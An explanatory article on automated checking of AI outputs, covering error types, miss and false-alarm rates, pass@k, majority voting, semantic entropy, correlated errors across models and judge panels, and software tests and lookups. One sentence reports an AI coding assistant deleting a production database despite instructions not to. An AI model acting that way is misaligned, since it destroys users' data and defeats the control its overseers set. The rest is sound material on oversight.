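# Automated checking of AI outputs, and whether errors disappear as systems improve

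## What checking an AI output involves, and the claim that errors fade

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write prose, computer code and mathematical arguments. When a developer connects them to other software, they can also take actions such as booking a flight or changing a database. Some of their output is wrong, and the errors tend to look much like correct output. Automated checking uses a procedure to accept, reject or score each output, so that a person does not have to read everything. As models have improved, some people in the industry have begun to say that errors are disappearing and that checking will become unnecessary.

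*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the two roles involved in checking. A generator takes a problem and samples a response from a probability distribution, so it can give different responses to the same problem. A checker, which the paper calls a "verifier", takes the problem and the response and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject, without access to the right answer. The checker may be a program, another model, the same model with a new prompt, or a person.

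Cook writes in *Automation and Validation* that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable, provided somebody can identify the other 10%. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them together to confirm the answer is trivial. AI outputs are difficult to check, though, because they are, in Cook's phrase, "plausible by construction".

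### How an output can be wrong

The most familiar error is the false fact, or hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes how the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of one author's PhD dissertation, and it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. A model can also abstain, or decline to answer when unsure. An abstention is neither right nor wrong, so a model can lower its error rate by abstaining more often without answering any more questions correctly.

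Code can contain faults that only certain inputs expose. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a contest program that passed every benchmark test but failed on an input that the researchers' checker later generated. Errors in reasoning can also be hard to spot. Zhou and colleagues found that strong models often make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution is well structured but wrong.

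Omissions are hard to detect because every sentence in the output may be true. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports on a Yale School of Medicine study in which AI-written clinical notes often left out important details, including how long the patient had had the symptoms. Checking such a note line by line won't reveal what is missing, so the checker needs a list of what the note should include. Lastly, a system may ignore an instruction. The coding company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database, which held live data, despite being instructed not to.

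### Misses, false alarms and what is left over

A miss is a wrong output that the checker accepts, like the contest program above. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, so a checker that accepts 10 of 100 wrong answers has a miss rate of 10%. A false alarm is a right output that the checker rejects, such as a correct answer rejected for lacking a phrase that the task didn't require. The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the checker rejects. The residual error rate is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the checker accepts 500 outputs and 5 of them are wrong, the residual error rate is 1%.

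Miss rates and residual error rates have different denominators, which is easy to overlook. A miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker fails to catch. A residual error rate also depends on how often the generator errs, so it can be low even with a poor checker if the generator rarely makes mistakes.

The more usual terms, "false positive" and "false negative", have opposite meanings in different papers. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect bad citations, a false positive is a sound citation that the tool flags. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), a false positive is a buggy program that passes its tests, which would be a false negative under *HALLMARK*'s definition.

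The same checker can both miss errors and raise false alarms. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined incorrect verdicts by leading models grading work against a list of requirements. The models sometimes missed failures because they accepted fragmentary evidence as fully meeting a requirement. They also sometimes added requirements of their own, such as specific wording, which led to false alarms. Whether a given model leaned toward misses or false alarms depended on the kind of task.

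Accepted outputs alone can't show how many errors a checker misses, because those errors went unnoticed. One way to estimate the miss rate is to plant known errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors across ten papers and counted how many each AI reviewer found. The general-purpose models together caught 91, a pooled miss rate of 9%, and adding the commercial reviewing tools raised the total to 93. However, a language model decided whether each complaint matched a planted error, with only a few spot checks by hand, and planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make unprompted. The more successful systems also raised more issues overall, so they may have found some of the planted errors by flagging more.

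An output can therefore pass a check and still be wrong. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on the use of AI agents in economic theory, makes this point about a protocol in which one model attacks another's proofs. A failed attack shows only that those attempts did not refute the claim, and the protocol would not detect a flawed step that both models share.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is the difficulty of the tasks a system can do. Researchers usually measure it by average success on a test set, so a model that solves 60% of the problems counts as more capable than one that solves 40%. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds at tasks it can do, across repeats and small changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreliable customer-service agent at an airline (an agent is a model that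 acts through software tools). The agent gets the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are right. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts. Over three attempts, the chance that all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Pass@k is suitable when one good solution is enough and somebody can recognise it, while pass^k is suitable for work such as customer service, where every attempt needs to be right.

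In practice researchers run a task n times, count c successes and estimate both quantities from the counts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets the two formulas side by side:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad k \le n$$

Each fraction is the number of ways to pick k attempts that all failed, or all succeeded, divided by the number of ways to pick any k attempts. Suppose that approval was the right answer in the refund case, so that n = 5 and c = 3. For k = 2, pass@2 is 90% and pass^2 is 30%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses the first formula because the simpler 1 − (1 − p)² consistently underestimates pass@2. With the observed 60% as p, the simpler formula gives 84%. The second measure comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a simulated customer-service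 test. Both estimates assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones, which would be false if the agent had already paid out the refund.

Two agents can have the same average success rate, say 60%, but differ in consistency. If one always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^5, averaged over tasks, is still 60%. If the other has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at every task, its pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, although its pass@5 is 99%. A company could deploy the consistent agent only on the tasks it handles, but it couldn't do this with the erratic one because nobody knows in advance where it will fail.

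### Four families of automated check

Automated checks work by repetition, tests, proofs or model review. Repetition means asking one or more models the same question several times and comparing the answers. Tests run the output or compare it with rules and records; a unit test, for example, feeds an input to a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. For a machine-checked proof, the generator writes its argument in a formal language, and a proof assistant (a program such as Lean) verifies each step towards a specification, which states precisely what a correct output must satisfy. Model review uses another language model, either a judge model, which grades the output according to a prompt, or a trained verifier, which has learned from labelled examples to score answers or single steps. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that unit tests are less comprehensive than proof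 checkers because they check only the code's external behaviour. Model reviewers can handle free-form work that no test covers, but Anthropic's guide says that they need calibration against human graders.

### Three readings of the claim

"Errors disappear as the technology matures" can mean at least three things:

1. On a fixed task, the error rate falls from one generation of models to the next.
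2. The total number of undetected errors falls.
3. Separate checking becomes unnecessary.

A falling error rate is the easiest of these to document. In *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, Nielsen plotted 72 models by release date against their hallucination rate on one public leaderboard. His regression line fell by 3 percentage points a year and, if extended, would reach zero in February 2027. Nielsen warns that the line is not a true predictor. The leaderboard's rates also come from HHEM-2.1, itself a model that detects hallucinations. Any error it misses is counted as correct, so if errors become harder to detect, the measured decline will exaggerate the real one.

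The number of undetected errors equals the number of outputs, times the share that are wrong, times the checker's miss rate. Benchmark trends concern only the share that are wrong, and in actual use that share depends on what people ask for, which may get harder as models get better. The number of outputs grows as people use the systems more. The miss rate can also change. Axios notes that obvious hallucinations are easy to catch but convincing ones cause trouble, and that people might stop checking facts altogether once the systems are right often enough.

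Dropping checking altogether is a bigger step still. In a CNBC interview, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that AI was "no longer hallucinating". The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* disputes this and points out that, if it were true, AI-written code could go straight into production and a human in the loop would be mostly unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues respond to an academic version of the claim, that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable and need no separate evaluation. They answer that this holds only in the limit of perfect accuracy. Short of that limit, whether to drop checking depends on how much harm an undetected error would do and how much effort the check takes, and an error rate measures neither. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds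 on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable on its own.

### What happens to 1,000 outputs

An example shows how much the three readings can differ. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and the checker has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The checker rejects 180 of the wrong outputs and accepts the other 20. It also rejects 40 of the 800 right ones, so 180 of its 220 rejections, or 82%, are justified.

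If a better generator produces only 20 wrong outputs per 1,000 and the checker stays the same, two wrong outputs pass. The checker catches the other 18 but also rejects 49 of the 980 right outputs, so only 27% of its rejections are justified. If the remaining errors are harder to see and the miss rate rises to 50%, 10 wrong outputs pass, so a tenfold drop in the generator's errors only halves the number that get through.

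| Wrong per 1,000 | Miss rate | Wrong outputs that pass | Right outputs rejected | Rejections that are justified | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 40 | 82% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 10% | 2 | 49 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 49 | 17% | 1.1% |
| 20 | no checker | 20 | 0 | – | 2.0% |

A firm that doubles its use of the model in the meantime, with the miss rate at 50%, is back to 20 undetected errors.

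The rise in the miss rate is an assumption here, but it has some experimental support. Zhou and colleagues had one mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-72B, check mathematical solutions from generators of different strength. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak generator, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B, so its miss rate rose from 32% to 83%. The same pattern held for nearly all the checkers they tried, in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Their main experiments used open models of up to 72 billion parameters plus GPT-4o, all much weaker than today's best models. They also held the checker fixed while the generator improved, whereas in real use both may improve together. They did find that models which solve more problems themselves generally check better, though the extra ability helped little on the hardest problems.

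When errors are rare, that alone is enough to produce a flood of false alarms, even if the errors are no harder to detect. Axelsson (1999) argued this about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*: when break-ins are rare, the false-alarm rate limits a detector's performance. *HALLMARK* provides a modern example. If 2% of citations were bad, only 4% of those that GPT-5.1 flagged would be bad, so about 24 in 25 flags would be false alarms. This implies that the model is only about twice as likely to flag a bad citation as a good one, whereas the imaginary checker above is 18 times as likely to flag a wrong output as a right one. Even the best tool in the benchmark would raise four or five false alarms for each real catch when 1–2% of citations are bad.

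People who look into each rejection will notice that most are mistaken, and may well conclude that the checker is no longer useful. If they switch it off when 2% of outputs are wrong, all 20 errors get through, as many as when the generator made ten times as many errors and the checker was running. If they keep it, they investigate 67 rejections to stop 18 errors, or 59 to stop 10 if the errors have become harder to see. That is probably too much work for a tool that suggests slogans, but worth it for one that issues refunds or edits patient records.

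## Repeated answers, voting between models, and shared errors

Comparing several answers to the same question is the easiest automated check to set up, because it needs no test, formal proof or record of the right answer. A system can output the most common answer, or use the amount of agreement to decide whether to accept an output. Both uses assume that wrong answers differ from one another more than right answers do.

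### Several answers from one model

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a probability distribution. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable one, so each question gets a single answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) replaced that single answer with a vote. The user first prompts the model to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting). The model then makes several attempts, choosing words at random according to their probabilities so that the attempts differ. Finally, a program ignores the reasoning and picks the final answer that occurs most often:

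$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of attempt $i$, $A$ is the set of possible answers, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the idea is that many valid lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to answers that differ from each other.

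The early gains from voting were large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM-540B, an older Google model, solved 56.5% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K set with one attempt each and 74.4% with a vote over 40 attempts. Attempts beyond about 40 added little.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces the case for larger votes to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each of $n$ voters ($n$ being odd) is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is

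$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ voters are right. For five voters who are each right 70% of the time, the terms for three, four and five right votes are 31%, 36% and 17%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. Nine such voters reach 90%. If $p$ is above one half, which is Condorcet's condition, the majority's accuracy climbs towards 100% as more voters join. It falls towards zero if $p$ is below one half. For example, five voters who are each right 40% of the time reach only 32%.

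Repeated attempts by one model meet the independence requirement if each run starts afresh. But $p$ is then the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly, which varies between questions. The two agents described earlier both succeed 60% of the time, one always on the same tasks and the other at random. If the tasks are yes-or-no questions, a majority vote over five runs raises the erratic agent's accuracy to 68% but leaves the consistent agent's at 60%, because the consistent agent gives the same answer every time. Average accuracy alone therefore can't show how much voting will help.

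When a question has more than two possible answers, a vote over a model's repeated attempts can pick the right one even if the model usually gets the question wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time, with the other 70% spread over many wrong answers, so that the right answer is still the most common. The guide also states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of attempts, but this is true only of questions where the right answer is the one the model gives most often. If the model gives a single wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30%, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win.

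### Disagreement as a warning sign

A vote ignores the winning answer's margin. An answer can win with ten attempts out of ten or with four out of ten, and the narrower win suggests that the model is guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used the margin to check for confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they repeated an identical question about what the cancer drug sotorasib acts on, one model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* gives a common explanation for this inconsistency, that training rewards fluent answers over admissions of ignorance.

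Counting identical answers works for numbers and option letters, but two sentences can use different words and mean the same thing. Semantic entropy gets round this in three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times (ten in the main experiments).
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. A program measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

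The measure of spread is entropy. In the simplest version, $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* illustrates the method with four answers about the location of the Eiffel Tower. Three say Paris in different words and one says Rome. Grouped by meaning, the answers split 75% to 25%, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. If all four had said Paris in different words, the entropy would be zero. A program that compared only the wording would count four different answers in both cases and give 2 bits.

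Farquhar and colleagues measured how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for a method that has the model judge whether its own answer is true. The models tested had 7 to 70 billion parameters and are far weaker than today's best. Semantic entropy did about equally well at every size, but larger models seemed to judge their own answers better, so the gap between those two methods may be narrower now.

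With a score of 0.790, the method can still miss many errors and raise many false alarms. Some false alarms come from the grouping step. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it gave the year in some answers and the full date in others. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may cover different things. The researchers split each text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

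The more serious weakness is that entropy doesn't detect errors the model repeats. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is zero, just as it would be for a right answer given ten times. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with misconceptions learned from training data or with systematic failures of reasoning. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* similarly says that explanations can be confident and low in entropy but still invalid.

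### Votes between models

Asking a different model may catch a repeated error, because companies train their models on different data and with different methods, and the second model may not share the first one's misconception. But Condorcet's result requires the models to err independently, which they don't do when they have learned the same misconception.

Shared errors make majority voting less accurate. Suppose nine models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. On 44% of the questions they all follow a common source, which is also right 70% of the time, and on the other 56% they answer independently. The correlation between any two models' errors is then 0.44. The majority is right about 81% of the time, instead of the 90% that nine independent voters would reach. Adding more models can't raise this above 87%, because every model repeats the common source's mistakes.

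Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem, which Kohli applies to panels of models:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Here $r$ is the average correlation between the errors of pairs of voters. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions. The formula comes from the variance of an average, since $n$ measurements with correlation $r$ estimate an average only as precisely as $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones would. Nine voters with a correlation of 0.44 count as 9 / 4.52, or about two. The number of effective votes stays below $1/r$, which is 2.3 in this case, however many voters are added. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain, not the majority's accuracy, which also depends on how accurate the voters are and on which questions they fail together.

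### The precedent in software

Engineers tried voting long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. The argument for it assumed that versions written independently would also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

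Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the work. Each program took simulated radar readings and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the experiment. More than one programmer overlooked one of the ways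 three points can form a straight line. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the shared faults involved programmers from both universities, so the teaching at one of them can't explain the overlap.

Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the assumption of independence implied, not that it was useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify that assumption for software that must almost never fail. Some proponents of the method attacked the 1986 study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

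Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding tools. They gave the original specification to five tools running 23 different models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake, made by many programs across tools and languages, was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

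Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority output of each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Much of that fall came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Discarding it would have lowered the average for single programs to about 173. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because two programs that share a fault outvote the third.

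*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs in five programming languages for 224 contest-style problems. The researchers defined reliability as the share of problems on which a program, or a majority vote at each test, passes every test. Reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a vote of five. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and that percentage fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt. When the researchers read the faulty code, they often found that failures that had looked different had the same underlying fault.

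### How often language models make the same mistake

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared more than 350 models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from Hugging Face's public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. On HELM this happened 60% of the time, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. In a third test, 20 models rated how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and their errors were also strongly correlated.

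Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models, so a buyer who chooses models from different companies can't be sure that their errors will be independent.

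Random choice is a weak baseline, though. When a question has one tempting wrong option, people who have never met tend to choose it, and models with little in common may do the same. Faulty answer keys also increase measured agreement on wrong answers, because well-informed models agree on the right answer and are all marked wrong. This could explain some of the extra agreement between accurate models. The cause of the agreement matters when interpreting the studies, but a tempting wrong option spoils a vote whether the models chose it independently or learned the mistake from the same source.

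Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, and so will look alike even if their errors have nothing in common. The measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

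Observed agreement comes from the probabilities the two models give to each option. Chance agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would show if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A value of zero means no more similarity than chance. The researchers found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

This affects judge models too. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models without access to the solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is fair, because capable models resemble capable judges and also deserve higher scores, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family and only 67% of those from the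 larger Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. Kim and colleagues similarly found that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given that answer itself.

Kohli applied the effective-votes formula to a panel of nine judge models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The panel was tested on 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI they chose the better-fitting of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench the better of two responses. Kohli also simulated how a panel with the same individual error patterns would do if its members erred independently.

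| Test | Effective votes out of nine | Majority vote | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Using models from different suppliers hardly helped, since pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one.

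Some of the judges' "errors" on the first three tests may be reasonable readings, because the right answer there is whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which they disagreed. Ambiguity can't explain all of the correlation, however, because the RewardBench items have fixed answers and the correlation there was 0.44, higher than on MNLI.

The pattern also holds for newer models and specialised knowledge. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Flaws in the test caused a few of the shared failures, as some questions depended on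 a document the models didn't have and one had an answer option that contradicted itself.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer on 98.7% of questions. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' view that the models collectively contain the knowledge and voting fails to extract it. A program would need legal knowledge of its own to pick out the right answer each time.

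### When voting helps

Comparing a vote with the best single model is a demanding test, because nobody knows which model is best until someone has marked the answers. The votes look better against a typical member. The 15 models in the Colombian test averaged about 0.75, and the vote scored nearly ten points higher, beating 11 of them. Kohli's panel scored 72.0% on MNLI, while its members averaged 67.5%. If a user has no marked examples and several models of roughly equal standing, a vote protects against picking a poor one.

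The most favourable results come from accepting an output only when separate answers agree. In *Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation* (Naik, 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote questions and answers for India's civil service examination. Three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then answered the questions separately, and the system approved an item only when they all agreed. The share of correct items rose from 73.1% before the check to 93.9% among those that two models approved and 95.6% among those that three approved.

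The study had only 78 items. The three-model check approved 45, of which two were wrong, and rejected 33, of which 19 were right. Its residual error rate was 4.4%, but its false-alarm rate was 31%, so anyone using the system would have thrown away many good questions. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval for the residual error rate runs from about 1% to 15%, and the difference between two and three models may be due to chance. Naik also reports 57 correct items at the start, but the outcomes of the check add up to 62. On the second count, the starting accuracy was 79%, so the gain is smaller but still large.

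The multiple-choice format made the check possible because a program can compare answer letters. Naik notes that models word the same content in increasingly different ways as texts get longer, which makes direct comparison impractical. The format also forced models to pick an answer, sometimes when none of the options was correct. The study supports using agreement to filter short questions with fixed options. It provides little evidence about reports, code or advice, where the first difficulty is deciding whether two outputs agree.

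Kohli's data show the same benefit on a larger sample. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were right on 90.9% of these, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Accepting only unanimous answers would have cut the residual error rate from 28% to about 9%, but would have set aside two thirds of the items. If the judges' errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. A user who treats unanimity as near-certainty will therefore underestimate the risk several hundredfold.

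Asking one model the same question several times helps when it makes random errors on questions it can usually answer, but doesn't help when it gives the same answer every time, right or wrong. Voting between models works best when the models are about equally accurate and make errors on different questions. Small panels provide most of the benefit. Five of Kohli's judges provided 1.96 effective votes, and adding the other four raised this only to 2.18. Extra models can also lower accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of two other judges, raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 percentage points.

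A developer can use a modest set of labelled examples to estimate how many effective votes a group of models provides, whether the best model alone would beat the vote, and how many questions every model gets wrong in the same way. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 items. Errors that every model shares will pass any vote, so catching them requires a check outside the models, such as running the code or looking up the record.

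## Tests, rule checks and lookups

Tests, rule checks and lookups compare a model's output with something outside the model, such as a written rule, an expected result, a second program or a published record. Most of these checks are ordinary software. They usually return the same result when rerun on the same output, and a developer who doubts a result can find the rule behind it. But each check can detect only a narrow range of errors.

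| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format rule | An output and a description of its required form | Accept or reject | Wrong content in the right form |
| Static analysis | Code, which the tool reads without running | A list of warnings | Legal code that computes the wrong thing |
| Unit test | Code, chosen inputs and their expected results | Pass or fail for each input | Faults on inputs that nobody chose |
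| Property-based test | Code, a source of varied inputs and a statement that should hold for all of them | A pass, or an input that breaks the statement | Faults that the statement doesn't rule out |
| Differential test | Two programs and a shared set of inputs | The inputs on which their results differ | Faults that both programs share |
| Lookup | A citation or quotation and a record of the source | Match, mismatch or not found | A real source that doesn't support the claim |

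### A faulty leap-year function

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that returns True for leap years and False for other years. The model writes one that only tests whether the year is divisible by 4. But a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so the function returns True for 1900, which was not a leap year.

A format rule accepts the result, which is always True or False. Static analysis, which looks for problems such as misspelled variable names and mismatched data types, finds none. Unit tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024 all pass. They include a century year, but the short rule and the full rule agree on 2000. A coverage tool, which records how much of the code the tests run, would report 100%, since there is only one line. A fourth test, for 1900, fails and exposes the fault.

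A differential test can find the fault without anyone thinking to test 1900. Python's standard library includes a leap-year function, and a short program can run both functions on every year from 1600 to 2399. Their results differ for six of the 800 years: 1700, 1800, 1900, 2100, 2200 and 2300. But a comparison that covered only 1901 to 2099 would find no difference, and random inputs can miss the fault too. The function is wrong for three years in every 400, so a test on 100 random years has a 47% chance of finding nothing.

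In a property-based test, the programmer writes a statement that should always hold, and the tool searches for an exception. For example, any 400 consecutive years include 97 leap years. The faulty function gives 100, so it fails at once. It is also true that a year and the year 400 years later are either both leap years or both not. The faulty function satisfies this statement for every year because 400 is divisible by 4, so testing more inputs would never reveal the problem. A machine-checked proof could cover every year and the whole rule, but only if someone first wrote the rule down correctly.

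Static analysis is more useful when the fault is visible in the code itself. Compilers, which translate programs into a form a computer can run, also catch some of these faults by rejecting code that breaks the language's rules. Nogueira and Vieira (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified the errors in 86,726 pieces of model-written code that failed to compile or run properly. They also observed that models often left out basic checks on inputs and memory use. A static analysis tool with a rule for such omissions can catch them even when unit tests miss them because the test inputs are well-formed.

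### Citations and quotations

To check a citation, a program can first look up its identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code that many journals assign to each article). It can then compare the title, authors and year with the catalogue entry, and search the source's text for any quoted words. These steps catch invented papers, wrong dates and altered quotations.

Citation lookups don't catch a real source that fails to support the claim. If a model cites a genuine drug trial as evidence that the drug works, but the trial found no effect, every detail of the citation still matches. A quotation can also be exact but leave out the next sentence, which qualifies it. A person or another model has to read the passage to notice these errors. If a false statement has no citation, the lookup has nothing to check.

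False alarms come from gaps and variations in the records. A catalogue may lack a recent report, a preprint may have a different title from the published article, and a line break can split a quoted word. A missing record is therefore a reason to search further, and the program should report it separately from a mismatch.

### Tests that a model writes

Writing tests takes time, so developers increasingly have one model write both the code and its tests. The tests may then repeat any misunderstanding in the code. A model that leaves the century rule out of a leap-year function may also write a test that expects True for 1900. The faulty function passes this test, which a correct one would fail.

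*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests a model writes. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted Python tasks from three benchmarks, and the researchers kept faulty programs that failed no more than half of the benchmark's own tests. The models then wrote new tests, either in a conversation that already contained the faulty code or in a fresh one that contained only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written with the faulty code in the conversation detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected 25%.

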